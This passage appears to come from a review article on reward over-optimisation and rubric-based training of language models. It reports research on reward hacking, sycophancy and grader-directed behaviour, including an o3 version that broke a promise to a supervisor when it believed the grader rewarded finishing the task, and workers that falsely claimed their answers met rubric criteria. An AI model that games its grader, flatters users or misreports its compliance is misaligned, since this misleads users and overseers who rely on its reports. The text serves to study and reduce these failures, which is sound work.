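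OpenAI didn't isolate a cause. It called its explanation an early assessment, and it also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made some cases worse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can approve of an answer when she reads it and regret following it a month later, but an immediate rating records only her approval.

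### Training that teaches a worker to please its grader

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a worker can over-optimise for a scorer without having any representation of it. A capable model may also learn that a grader exists and adjust its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking. They measured it in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

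A model that acts to satisfy its grader and one that acts to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful work. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the other, and the second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies wrote code in the style their documents said the grader preferred, their beliefs about the grader were controlling their behaviour.

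Across 14 coding tests, versions from later in the training run sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and the evidence was mixed on the other two. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, the results changed comparatively little over the training run.

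In one experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

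The experiment shows a weakness in using a gold score to check for over-optimisation, because a worker that recognises the check as another grader may behave well while the check lasts. An evaluator who saw the 9% figure but not the 87% would be reassured. The grader in the documents was an automatic scorer of code, so the experiment doesn't show whether learned estimators encourage reward-seeking more than tests or rubrics do.

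### Combining several estimators

An ensemble averages the scores of several estimators, or takes the lowest, so that an output has to score well on all of them. If three estimators each have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.58 when the errors are independent, but 0.93 when they have a correlation of 0.8. Estimators that share training data and rely on the same surface cues are closer to the correlated case. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged ones, and averaging their scores wouldn't remove that bias.

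Averaging a good estimator with weaker ones can also lower accuracy. On human preferences from outside the training data, the average of the three reward models in *CSPF* chose correctly 58.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the best model alone. Combining their hidden states through a trained network raised accuracy to 61.7%, but a similar network on the best model alone reached 61.2%. These tests used fixed pairs, and ensembles may help more under optimisation, where an output has to exploit several estimators at once. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, though according to the title of one, they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

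### Limiting drift

Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the proxy score the worker could reach at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A limit on KL is also hard to set. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N selection for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one doesn't suit the other. A small, targeted change can greatly alter a worker's behaviour without adding much KL, while a harmless change of style can add a lot. Aouad and colleagues' law describes how the limit should grow with the data, but it doesn't give the starting value for a particular task. A developer still needs occasional scores from a more trustworthy judge than the estimator to find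 the peak.

### Fresh comparisons on current outputs

Collecting new comparisons as the worker changes addresses the problem more directly, because the estimator then learns about the outputs it has to score. *Chasing the Tail* calls this the standard remedy for over-optimisation, but also expensive and slow. The caption experiment supports it, since retraining on the worker's own outputs improved selection. RewardBench 2 also supports it, with the finding that a reward model works badly in training when its base model or prompts don't match the worker's.

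New comparisons correct only the errors that the people making them can see. If readers skim, they will keep preferring the worker that writes longer memos, and each round of data will reinforce the mistake. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had recent, favourable feedback from real users of the new model. For the heat-pump studies, a few comparisons by an analyst who recalculates the spreadsheet may improve the estimator more than hundreds of quick ones.

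### Length-reversed test pairs

A developer can test whether an estimator relies on a known cue by collecting pairs in which the cue favors the answer people rejected. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a set of 1,000 pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people had preferred the shorter one. An estimator that relies on length fails on these pairs, even if it does well on ordinary ones.

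This test can't detect a bias toward shorter answers, because an estimator that always prefers the shorter answer would score 100%. Several of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested have this bias. The developer therefore also needs pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, and should check that accuracy is similar on both sets.

Reversed pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated cue was labelled as worse. The share of the models' choices that conflicted with people's fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. The retraining therefore reduced the models' overall leaning more than it reduced their disagreements with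 people on individual pairs.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a developer removes one bias from an estimator, optimisation shifts towards the biases that remain. It cites a study in which a worker trained to exploit either flattery or length became worse on both. A developer who corrects for length should therefore also recheck formatting, confidence and flattery, preferably on outputs from a worker trained against the corrected estimator.

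## Does training against a rubric avoid those risks?

No, because a rubric's score is also a proxy. A worker can raise it by exploiting the verifier's mistakes, or by meeting the criteria while the rest of its work gets worse. Rubrics have still produced better workers than some other rewards, and researchers have found several ways to reduce these problems.

### Results in favour of rubrics

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of scorer directly in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a checklist of weighted yes/no questions for each of 130,000 requests that people had made to chatbots. To find the questions, the model read answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail.

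The worker, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each request. The larger model scored both answers on every question, with help from short programs where code could check the requirement. The researchers labelled the answer with the higher weighted average score as preferred and kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one question. They trained the worker on these pairs to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

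They repeated the training with four other scorers choosing the preferred answers. Two were reward models trained on preferences, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. The other two were the same 72-billion-parameter model, prompted to judge answers without a checklist. One gave a single overall rating, and the other averaged its ratings of four general qualities, such as honesty.

| Scorer used in training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
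|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original worker) | 79.9 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 78.5 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 78.3 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge, one overall rating | 77.8 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge, four general qualities | 77.7 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Checklist | 80.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks measure how many explicit requirements an answer meets. The last two report win rates against GPT-4, adjusted for style or length. The checklist was the only scorer that improved the worker on all five, but Skywork's reward model gave better results on the last two. The paper's title is therefore more accurate for requests with explicit requirements than for general ones. The first three benchmarks also resemble checklists, which favours a worker trained on one.

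Comparing the checklist with the judge that gave one overall rating is a better test of the checklist itself, because both used the same model and almost the same prompt. The checklist did better on every benchmark.

The reward models predicted preferences better than the checklist did. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, Skywork's model chose the better answer 98.1% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the checklist. Here too, benchmark accuracy predicted training results poorly.

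The experiment hardly tests over-optimisation, because the scorers labelled each pair once, before training. The worker couldn't find new kinds of answer that its scorer overrated. Even so, in early runs the worker sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues then added a criterion to every checklist, at the maximum weight, requiring answers to address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material.

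In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, so the scorer rated new answers throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 questions in medicine and another 20,000 in science. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini scored 16 of the worker's answers at a time.

The main baseline was a judge that gave each answer one rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over it of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on preferences, so the results show that a rubric makes a judge more useful in training, but not that a judge with a rubric beats a learned estimator.

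The best method also gave a single rating from 1 to 10, but with the rubric in the judge's prompt. It did better than adding up separate verdicts, so the gain came from what the criteria said and not from splitting the score. A smaller experiment on HealthBench shows how much the reference answers contributed:

| What the judge saw | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
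| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer achieved about two-thirds of the gain from the best rubric in the table.

On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the final answers, so a worker that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have looked better than it was. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, because that benchmark has an answer key.

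### When the verifier makes mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a worker gains from such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. In each field they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics for a gold score.

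Before training, they compared several verifiers' verdicts on the original worker's answers with the panel's majority verdict. In the table, false credit means the verifier credited a criterion that the panel did not.

| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credit, medicine | False credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
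| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

False credit matters more in training than missed credit, because reinforcement learning makes the answers that receive it more common.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated

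rejected share = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected / weight of all newly credited criteria

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Workers with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise as the smaller worker when trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini.

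The rejected share can exaggerate the problem. Many of the criteria whose verdict has just changed are probably ones the verifier judges inconsistently, which may be why the share starts so far above the 10% rate of false credit. The share can also rise simply because real improvements become rarer.

Other measures show, though, that the worker trained with GPT-4o-mini got worse late in training. In medicine, the panel's score for this worker rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, the worker improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain but remaining better than before training. The worker trained with the stronger verifier finished at 0.316. The weak verifier thus produced the same rise and fall in the gold score that Gao and colleagues found with reward models.

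The panel's judgments can be wrong too. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B and the three panel models agreed with the experts about equally well, with F1 scores of 79 to 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 74 to 76. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved, especially those given by GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger verifier.

### Three recurring mistakes

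Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits, and sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size.

In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. One criterion required the answer to explain each of at least three items, but the verifier accepted an answer that only included several relevant examples. If the heat-pump study's memo had to give a range and explain what drives it, a verifier would make this mistake by crediting a memo that gave only the range.

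In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer never said. For example, it accepted a recommendation without the explanation that the criterion also required. If a criterion requires the memo to state whether its total includes replacement units, a verifier might work this out from the spreadsheet and give credit, although a board member reading the memo still wouldn't know.

In the other 29%, the answer was about the right topic but didn't make the required point. For example, a heat-pump memo that discusses energy costs in general might get credit for a criterion about how electricity prices affect sales.

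GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. A developer can therefore look for these mistakes before training starts and prevent some of the first kind by splitting compound criteria.

### A cheaper sign that training should stop

Consulting three frontier models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that uses only the worker. They put the rubric in the worker's prompt and have it write some answers. They then measure how probable the worker finds each token of those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

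gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the worker becomes more likely to write the same answers without seeing the rubric as it would if it saw it.

In all four training runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The verifier's score always peaked at or near the end of training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

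Surprisingly, the check also showed that the original worker, before any training, scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the medical rubrics. Training without the rubrics in view never raised the score above 0.38. The worker could therefore already do much of what the rubrics required, but lacked information about which points they would reward.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect verifier wouldn't help with qualities that the rubric doesn't cover. To study this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the original medical worker and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained worker on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original worker on 78.4% when it didn't.

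The panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original worker | Trained worker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained worker's answers were also almost three times as long. The stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the harm. In a comparison judged by GPT-5.4 alone, the overall rating in medicine fell by 0.95 after training with GPT-OSS-120B and by 2.26 after training with GPT-4o-mini. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65, respectively.

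Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they contain. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Presence-based criteria, which ask for a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, made up 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which ask for the answer to be free of errors or unwanted content, made up 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble.

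Training raised the worker's pass rate on presence-based criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its pass rate on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a worker can add a standard disclaimer to any answer without knowing more medicine.

On questions where the worker met more of the presence-based criteria, its answers also tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. But the proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of those criteria it met. The extra errors seem to come from the worker making more claims, rather than being less careful about each one.

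This evidence is correlational. Testing the explanation would require changing the balance of criteria and training again, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work. HealthBench provides some indirect support. Absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in its physician-written rubrics, and the trained worker's overall rating fell by only 0.24 on its questions. However, those questions also differ from the training questions in other ways.

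Both sides of the comparison were also model judges, and the judges without rubrics still had instructions. Their prompt listed the first five qualities in the table, and it instructed them to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. So the disagreement is partly between two sets of instructions. No doctors or patients compared the answers, and people don't always dislike length. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often preferred the longer output.

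Adding criteria for faults could help, but the right ones are hard to write in advance. Gunjal and colleagues trained workers on model-written rubrics with and without criteria for common pitfalls, and the workers scored 37.2% on HealthBench either way. They suggest that a language model can't easily anticipate which mistakes a worker will make.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but uses only part of it at each training step. For each question, the method removes a random share of the criteria, keeping at least three, and scores all 16 of the worker's answers on the rest. This is meant to stop a trick for satisfying one criterion from earning a reward at every step.

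Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 4 points. One gains all 4 on a single criterion, and the other gains 1 on each of four criteria. If the method drops each criterion with a probability of 50%, both leads shrink to 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first lead and 1 point for the second. The training signal in favour of answers that exploit a single criterion is therefore less consistent. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

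They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the workers on other benchmarks, with Claude's grade serving as the gold score. Without dropout, the largest worker's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell more than 21 points from its peak. By then, much of the worker's output was repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit.

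The table shows average gold scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Worker | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With 50% dropout, the largest worker's score in science still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping training at the peak without dropout would have helped more, since the same worker reached 67.5 there, about 10 points above its late average with dropout. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't afford a gold judge and so doesn't know when to stop. It adds no verifier calls and hardly affects the score on the full training rubric.

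The share of dropped criteria matters. In medicine, dropping 60% gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little. The opposite method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a worker's answers differ most, lowered the late gold score from 28.2 to 27.0.

Random dropping works less well when a rubric has redundant criteria. If two criteria state the same requirement and the method drops each criterion half of the time, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together, which improved gold scores further in both fields and at every size. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

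### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout can't add a missing criterion. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing and vague criteria before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model wrote for a request. An attacking model then writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If the verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

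In one example, the task is to name the capital of France, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the system adds a criterion that catches the mistake.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to choose between pairs of answers from nine sets with known preferences. Accuracy was 70.1% with rubrics written directly from the request, 74.0% with the best competing method, and 77.1% with RubricArmor. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer.

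The team then trained three workers on rubrics for 2,000 requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of worker and measure, though often by small margins. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6% with RubricArmor's rubrics and to 32.4% with the best alternative.

This is only indirect evidence that the method prevents over-optimisation. RubricArmor led on every measure that adjusts for length or style, which suggests that its workers didn't gain mainly by writing more. But the experiment didn't track a gold score during training, so it can't show whether the usual decline came later or not at all. The attacks also depend on what one model generates and another classifies as a defect, so a flaw that neither model detects stays in the rubric.

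### Answers that merely claim to comply

A worker can also satisfy a verifier by saying that its answer is good. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, saw this in workers that first learned to imitate a stronger model's answers and then trained against rubrics. The stronger model had seen the rubrics and an instruction to maximise the score. When a physics question asked for a derivation, one worker claimed that its answer presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, gave that answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to another worker's answer that contained actual formulas.

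By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first worker's answers. When the researchers had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers with an instruction not to credit claims of correctness or compliance, the worker's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The verifier could therefore recognise many of these empty claims once its prompt warned against them.

For their final results, Wang, Shi and colleagues used a stricter check. GPT-4o-mini had to quote the passage that satisfied each criterion about content, and the researchers checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. They used this check only to grade workers after training, so its effect as a training reward is unknown. It would catch a missing derivation but not necessarily a wrong one, since a verifier can quote a false formula accurately.

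Their own remedy changes how the worker prepares for training. The worker writes its own answers instead of imitating complete ones, and a stronger model that can see the rubric shows it which next tokens would have been better at each point. Training against the rubric follows this preparation. Only 1.7% of the resulting worker's answers contained the suspicious phrases, and the second grading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. With the quotation check, a worker with 7 billion parameters scored 0.673 on HealthBench, compared with 0.607 after imitating complete answers and 0.583 with no preparation.

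The imitated answers may have caused the problem, because the stronger model was instructed to maximise the rubric score and the worker could have copied its claims of success. But the problem also appeared in a separate run without that instruction, in which the worker learned to write outlines that earned credit for content they didn't contain.

### Finding new criteria during training

Any rubric fixed in advance can miss a habit the worker develops later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training. At each step, it pairs answers from the current worker with answers from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair, looks for differences the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method typically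 adds about eight criteria per question before scoring the answers.

Suppose the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid. Both get full marks under the original rubric, but comparing them can produce a criterion that distinguishes them.

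Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. If true utility is a weighted sum of criteria, the error that an incomplete rubric introduces into a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the argument assumes that the new criteria and their weights are correct, and both come from o3-mini.

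They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with human-written rubrics. Having o3-mini add criteria during training improved results by up to 8% over the original rubrics alone, on tests that included AlpacaEval, GPQA and Arena-Hard. The rubrics for held-out questions from their own data contained none of the added criteria, so the trained model couldn't gain there simply by satisfying those criteria.

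RubricArmor does its extra work once, before training. OnlineRubrics needs new comparisons at every step, but it can respond to what the worker is doing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not include OnlineRubrics among their baselines, so it is unclear which is the better use of a developer's money.

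## Can a rubric be learned that matches a stakeholder's preferences?

OnlineRubrics has a language model decide which new criteria matter. A developer can instead learn criteria from the judgments of the people the work is for. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 do this, and their rubrics usually predict preferences better than rubrics a model writes unaided. It is less clear that the learned criteria are the actual reasons for people's preferences.

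A criterion explains a stakeholder's preference if changing the work on that criterion alone would change which output the stakeholder prefers. A criterion can also predict the preference without explaining it, if work the stakeholder likes tends to meet it. For example, if agents that check their sources also tend to add a source appendix, a criterion asking for an appendix would predict the head of strategy's choices, even though adding an appendix of irrelevant links wouldn't make her like a study more. Such a criterion may be good enough for choosing among five ordinary studies, but a worker trained on it will learn to add appendices.

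### A manager that questions the stakeholder

In ARCANE, which Masters and colleagues published in December 2025, the stakeholder answers questions from a language model called the manager before any work starts. For the heat-pump job, the questions might cover whether the board needs one figure or a range, and how recent the prices must be. The manager then writes a rubric of criteria whose weights add up to 1, with a program or a language model to check each one. The worker receives the rubric as instructions, and the manager uses it to score the finished outputs and pick the best. The stakeholder can edit the criteria and weights without retraining anything.

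The experiment used 219 GDPval tasks, 175 for training and 44 for testing. Experts had written a rubric of about 12 criteria for each task, following instructions to put 20–30% of the weight on the required files and structure, 40–50% on correctness, and 20–30% on qualities such as clarity. Code checked about a quarter of the criteria and a language model checked the rest. On 20 tasks that two annotators covered independently, their weights differed by only 3.2 points on average, though the shared instructions probably contributed to this agreement.

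The score under the expert's rubric served as the true utility. A language model played the stakeholder and answered the manager's questions based on that utility. A real head of strategy would know her own preferences less precisely.

### Two training stages

The manager was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the worker was GPT-5. In the first stage, the manager learned to imitate invented conversations that ended in a rubric consistent with the expert's.

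The second stage was reinforcement learning. The manager wrote four rubrics for a task, the worker produced one output from each, and the outputs were scored against the expert's rubric. Training made the manager more likely to write the rubrics that had led to above-average outputs. It also revisited the tasks the manager had done worst on.

Two penalties reduced the reward. The first was for questions:

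question cost = ln(1 + 0.1 · easy + 0.5 · medium + hard) / ln 16

Here easy, medium and hard are the numbers of questions that the simulated stakeholder judges to be at each level of difficulty. The penalty is 0.25 for one hard question and 1 for fifteen. The second penalty rises in the same logarithmic way with the money and time needed to check the rubric. It gives more weight to time, which encourages criteria that verifiers can check in parallel.

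The paper is inconsistent about how strongly the first penalty discouraged questions. It multiplies the question cost by 0.05, so one hard question should lower the reward by about 0.01. But it also reports a penalty of roughly 18% of the reward for one question and 60% for ten.

The reinforcement stage rewards a rubric for the work it leads to, not for ranking outputs correctly, so any improvement in ranking is a by-product. For example, a rubric that reminds the worker to check its totals could earn a high reward even if its weights were poor.

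### Results on 44 tasks

The table shows the average true return, which is the score under the expert's rubric.

| Rubric given to the worker | One output | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Manager after supervised training | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Manager after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| The expert's own rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With eight outputs, the fully trained manager achieved about 70% of the improvement from the expert's rubric. Its lead over the manager with only supervised training is less certain. It did better on 22 tasks and worse on 19, but the lead was statistically significant (p = 0.018) in a test that also accounts for the size of the differences. Masters and colleagues give the average improvement per task as 0.044, but their two averages, 0.682 and 0.746, differ by 0.064. The two differences should be equal on the same 44 tasks, so at least one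 figure must be wrong or cover different tasks.

The comparison with no rubric changes two things at once, because the worker has less guidance and the manager chooses among the outputs by its own preference. The results for one output partly separate these effects, since there is nothing to choose. With one output, guidance from the fully trained manager's rubric raised the return by 0.04, and the remaining 0.12 came from having eight outputs. To measure how much the rubric helps as a scorer, the researchers would have had to use it to choose among outputs written without it.

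It is also unclear what the best-of-8 figures measure. The main text describes choosing an output with the learned rubric, but an appendix defines the main metric as the highest true return among the outputs. Under that definition, the figures would not measure how well the learned rubric selects outputs. The result for no rubric is evidence against the appendix's definition, because the best of eight varied outputs should score above the average one. However, going from one output to eight gained 0.12 with the learned rubric and only 0.11 with the expert's, even though selecting with the expert's rubric gives the truly best output by definition. The learned rubric could gain more only if its outputs varied more, or if the figures do report the maximum.

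### What an NDCG of 0.87 means

To test the rubric as a scorer, Masters and colleagues compared its ranking of eight outputs with the expert rubric's ranking. They used normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from research on search engines that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. If u₁ is the true utility of the output ranked first, u₂ of the one ranked second, and so on, then

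DCG = u₁/log₂2 + u₂/log₂3 + u₃/log₂4 + …

NDCG = DCG in the scorer's order / DCG in the correct order

A perfect ranking scores 1. The average score was 0.800 when the untrained manager wrote a rubric without asking questions, 0.810 after supervised training, and 0.872 after reinforcement learning.

A scorer can rank outputs in the wrong order and still get a high NDCG. If two outputs are worth 0.9 and 0.5, the right order gives 0.9 + 0.5/1.585 = 1.22 and the wrong order gives 0.5 + 0.9/1.585 = 1.07. A scorer that gets this only comparison wrong therefore has an NDCG of 1.07/1.22 = 0.88.

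The NDCG of a ranking of eight outputs depends on how much their utilities differ. If the utilities average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15, a random order has an NDCG of about 0.92 and a fully reversed order about 0.85. The reported averages are so low that the utilities must have varied much more than this, perhaps because some outputs failed outright. But choosing among eight outputs with the expert's rubric raised utility by only 0.11, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.08. These two estimates of the spread are hard to reconcile, and there was no random ranking for comparison. Other measures improved only modestly. For example, the average number of swaps among the top outputs fell from 2.20 to 2.13 per task.

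Each version of the manager also ranked the outputs that its own rubrics had produced. If reinforcement learning made those outputs more similar in quality, NDCG would have risen even if the ranking had not improved.

The gains varied by type of work. NDCG rose by 12.5% on legal and compliance tasks and by 11.5% on content and communication, but by only 1.9% on data analysis, the category closest to the heat-pump study. It fell by 8.1% on operational tasks. Because the 44 tasks were split among at least four categories, some of these differences may be due to chance.

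### Whose preferences ARCANE matched

ARCANE's results show that a small model can learn to write rubrics that lead to work that scores higher on an expert's rubric. They don't show that the learned rubrics match anyone's overall preferences, because the test used the expert's rubric, a weighted checklist, as the true utility. Because that rubric adds up scores on separate criteria, the test also couldn't reveal the problems that arise when overall quality isn't such a sum.

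Masters and colleagues prove that learning from scores, comparisons or rankings ranks work in the same order, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The proof assumes that all these judgments reflect the same underlying utility, but in *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' comparisons and rubric scores often gave different orders. GDPval's experts compare whole deliverables, so a stronger test would check whether the deliverable they prefer also scores higher on the learned rubric.

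For one task, planning a vendor layout for an event, the paper prints learned criteria beside the expert's. The expert required that no two vendors share a table number, and the manager wrote a criterion that detects duplicate table assignments. The researchers acknowledge that nothing in the training prevents the manager from learning criteria that correlate with utility without contributing to it, although the criteria for this task look like real reasons.

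### Criteria drawn from contrasting pairs

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from about 36,600 real comparisons, each between a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request. A language model reads each pair and proposes criteria that the preferred answer meets better. By contrast, asking what makes a good answer tends to produce criteria that both answers meet.

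The criteria go into a shared bank, which ends up with 1,024 of them. To compare two answers, a judge decides whether each answer meets criterion i and which is better on it. The result, zᵢ, is between −1.25 and 1.25. The system then calculates a margin:

F = sum of αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

Here wᵢ is the general weight of criterion i, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to request x. A small network predicts αᵢ(x) from the words of the request. Training minimises ln(1 + e^(−F)), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with F in place of a difference in scores. The system is therefore a learned utility estimator whose inputs are verdicts on written criteria.

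Training runs for three rounds. After the first two, the method finds the pairs that the system gets wrong or barely gets right. A language model writes a plausible but worse alternative to each preferred answer, and these difficult cases yield new criteria. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the cases closest to it.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on RubricBench, 1,147 pairs chosen because their surface cues often mislead judges. All four rows use the same judge model.

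| Criteria given to the judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge for each request | 59.0% |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8% |
| Written by people for each request | 83.1% |

A strong Skywork reward model reached 61.0%. On three broader benchmarks, however, the learned criteria raised the judge's average only from 87.0% to 87.2%, while the reward model averaged 90.3%.

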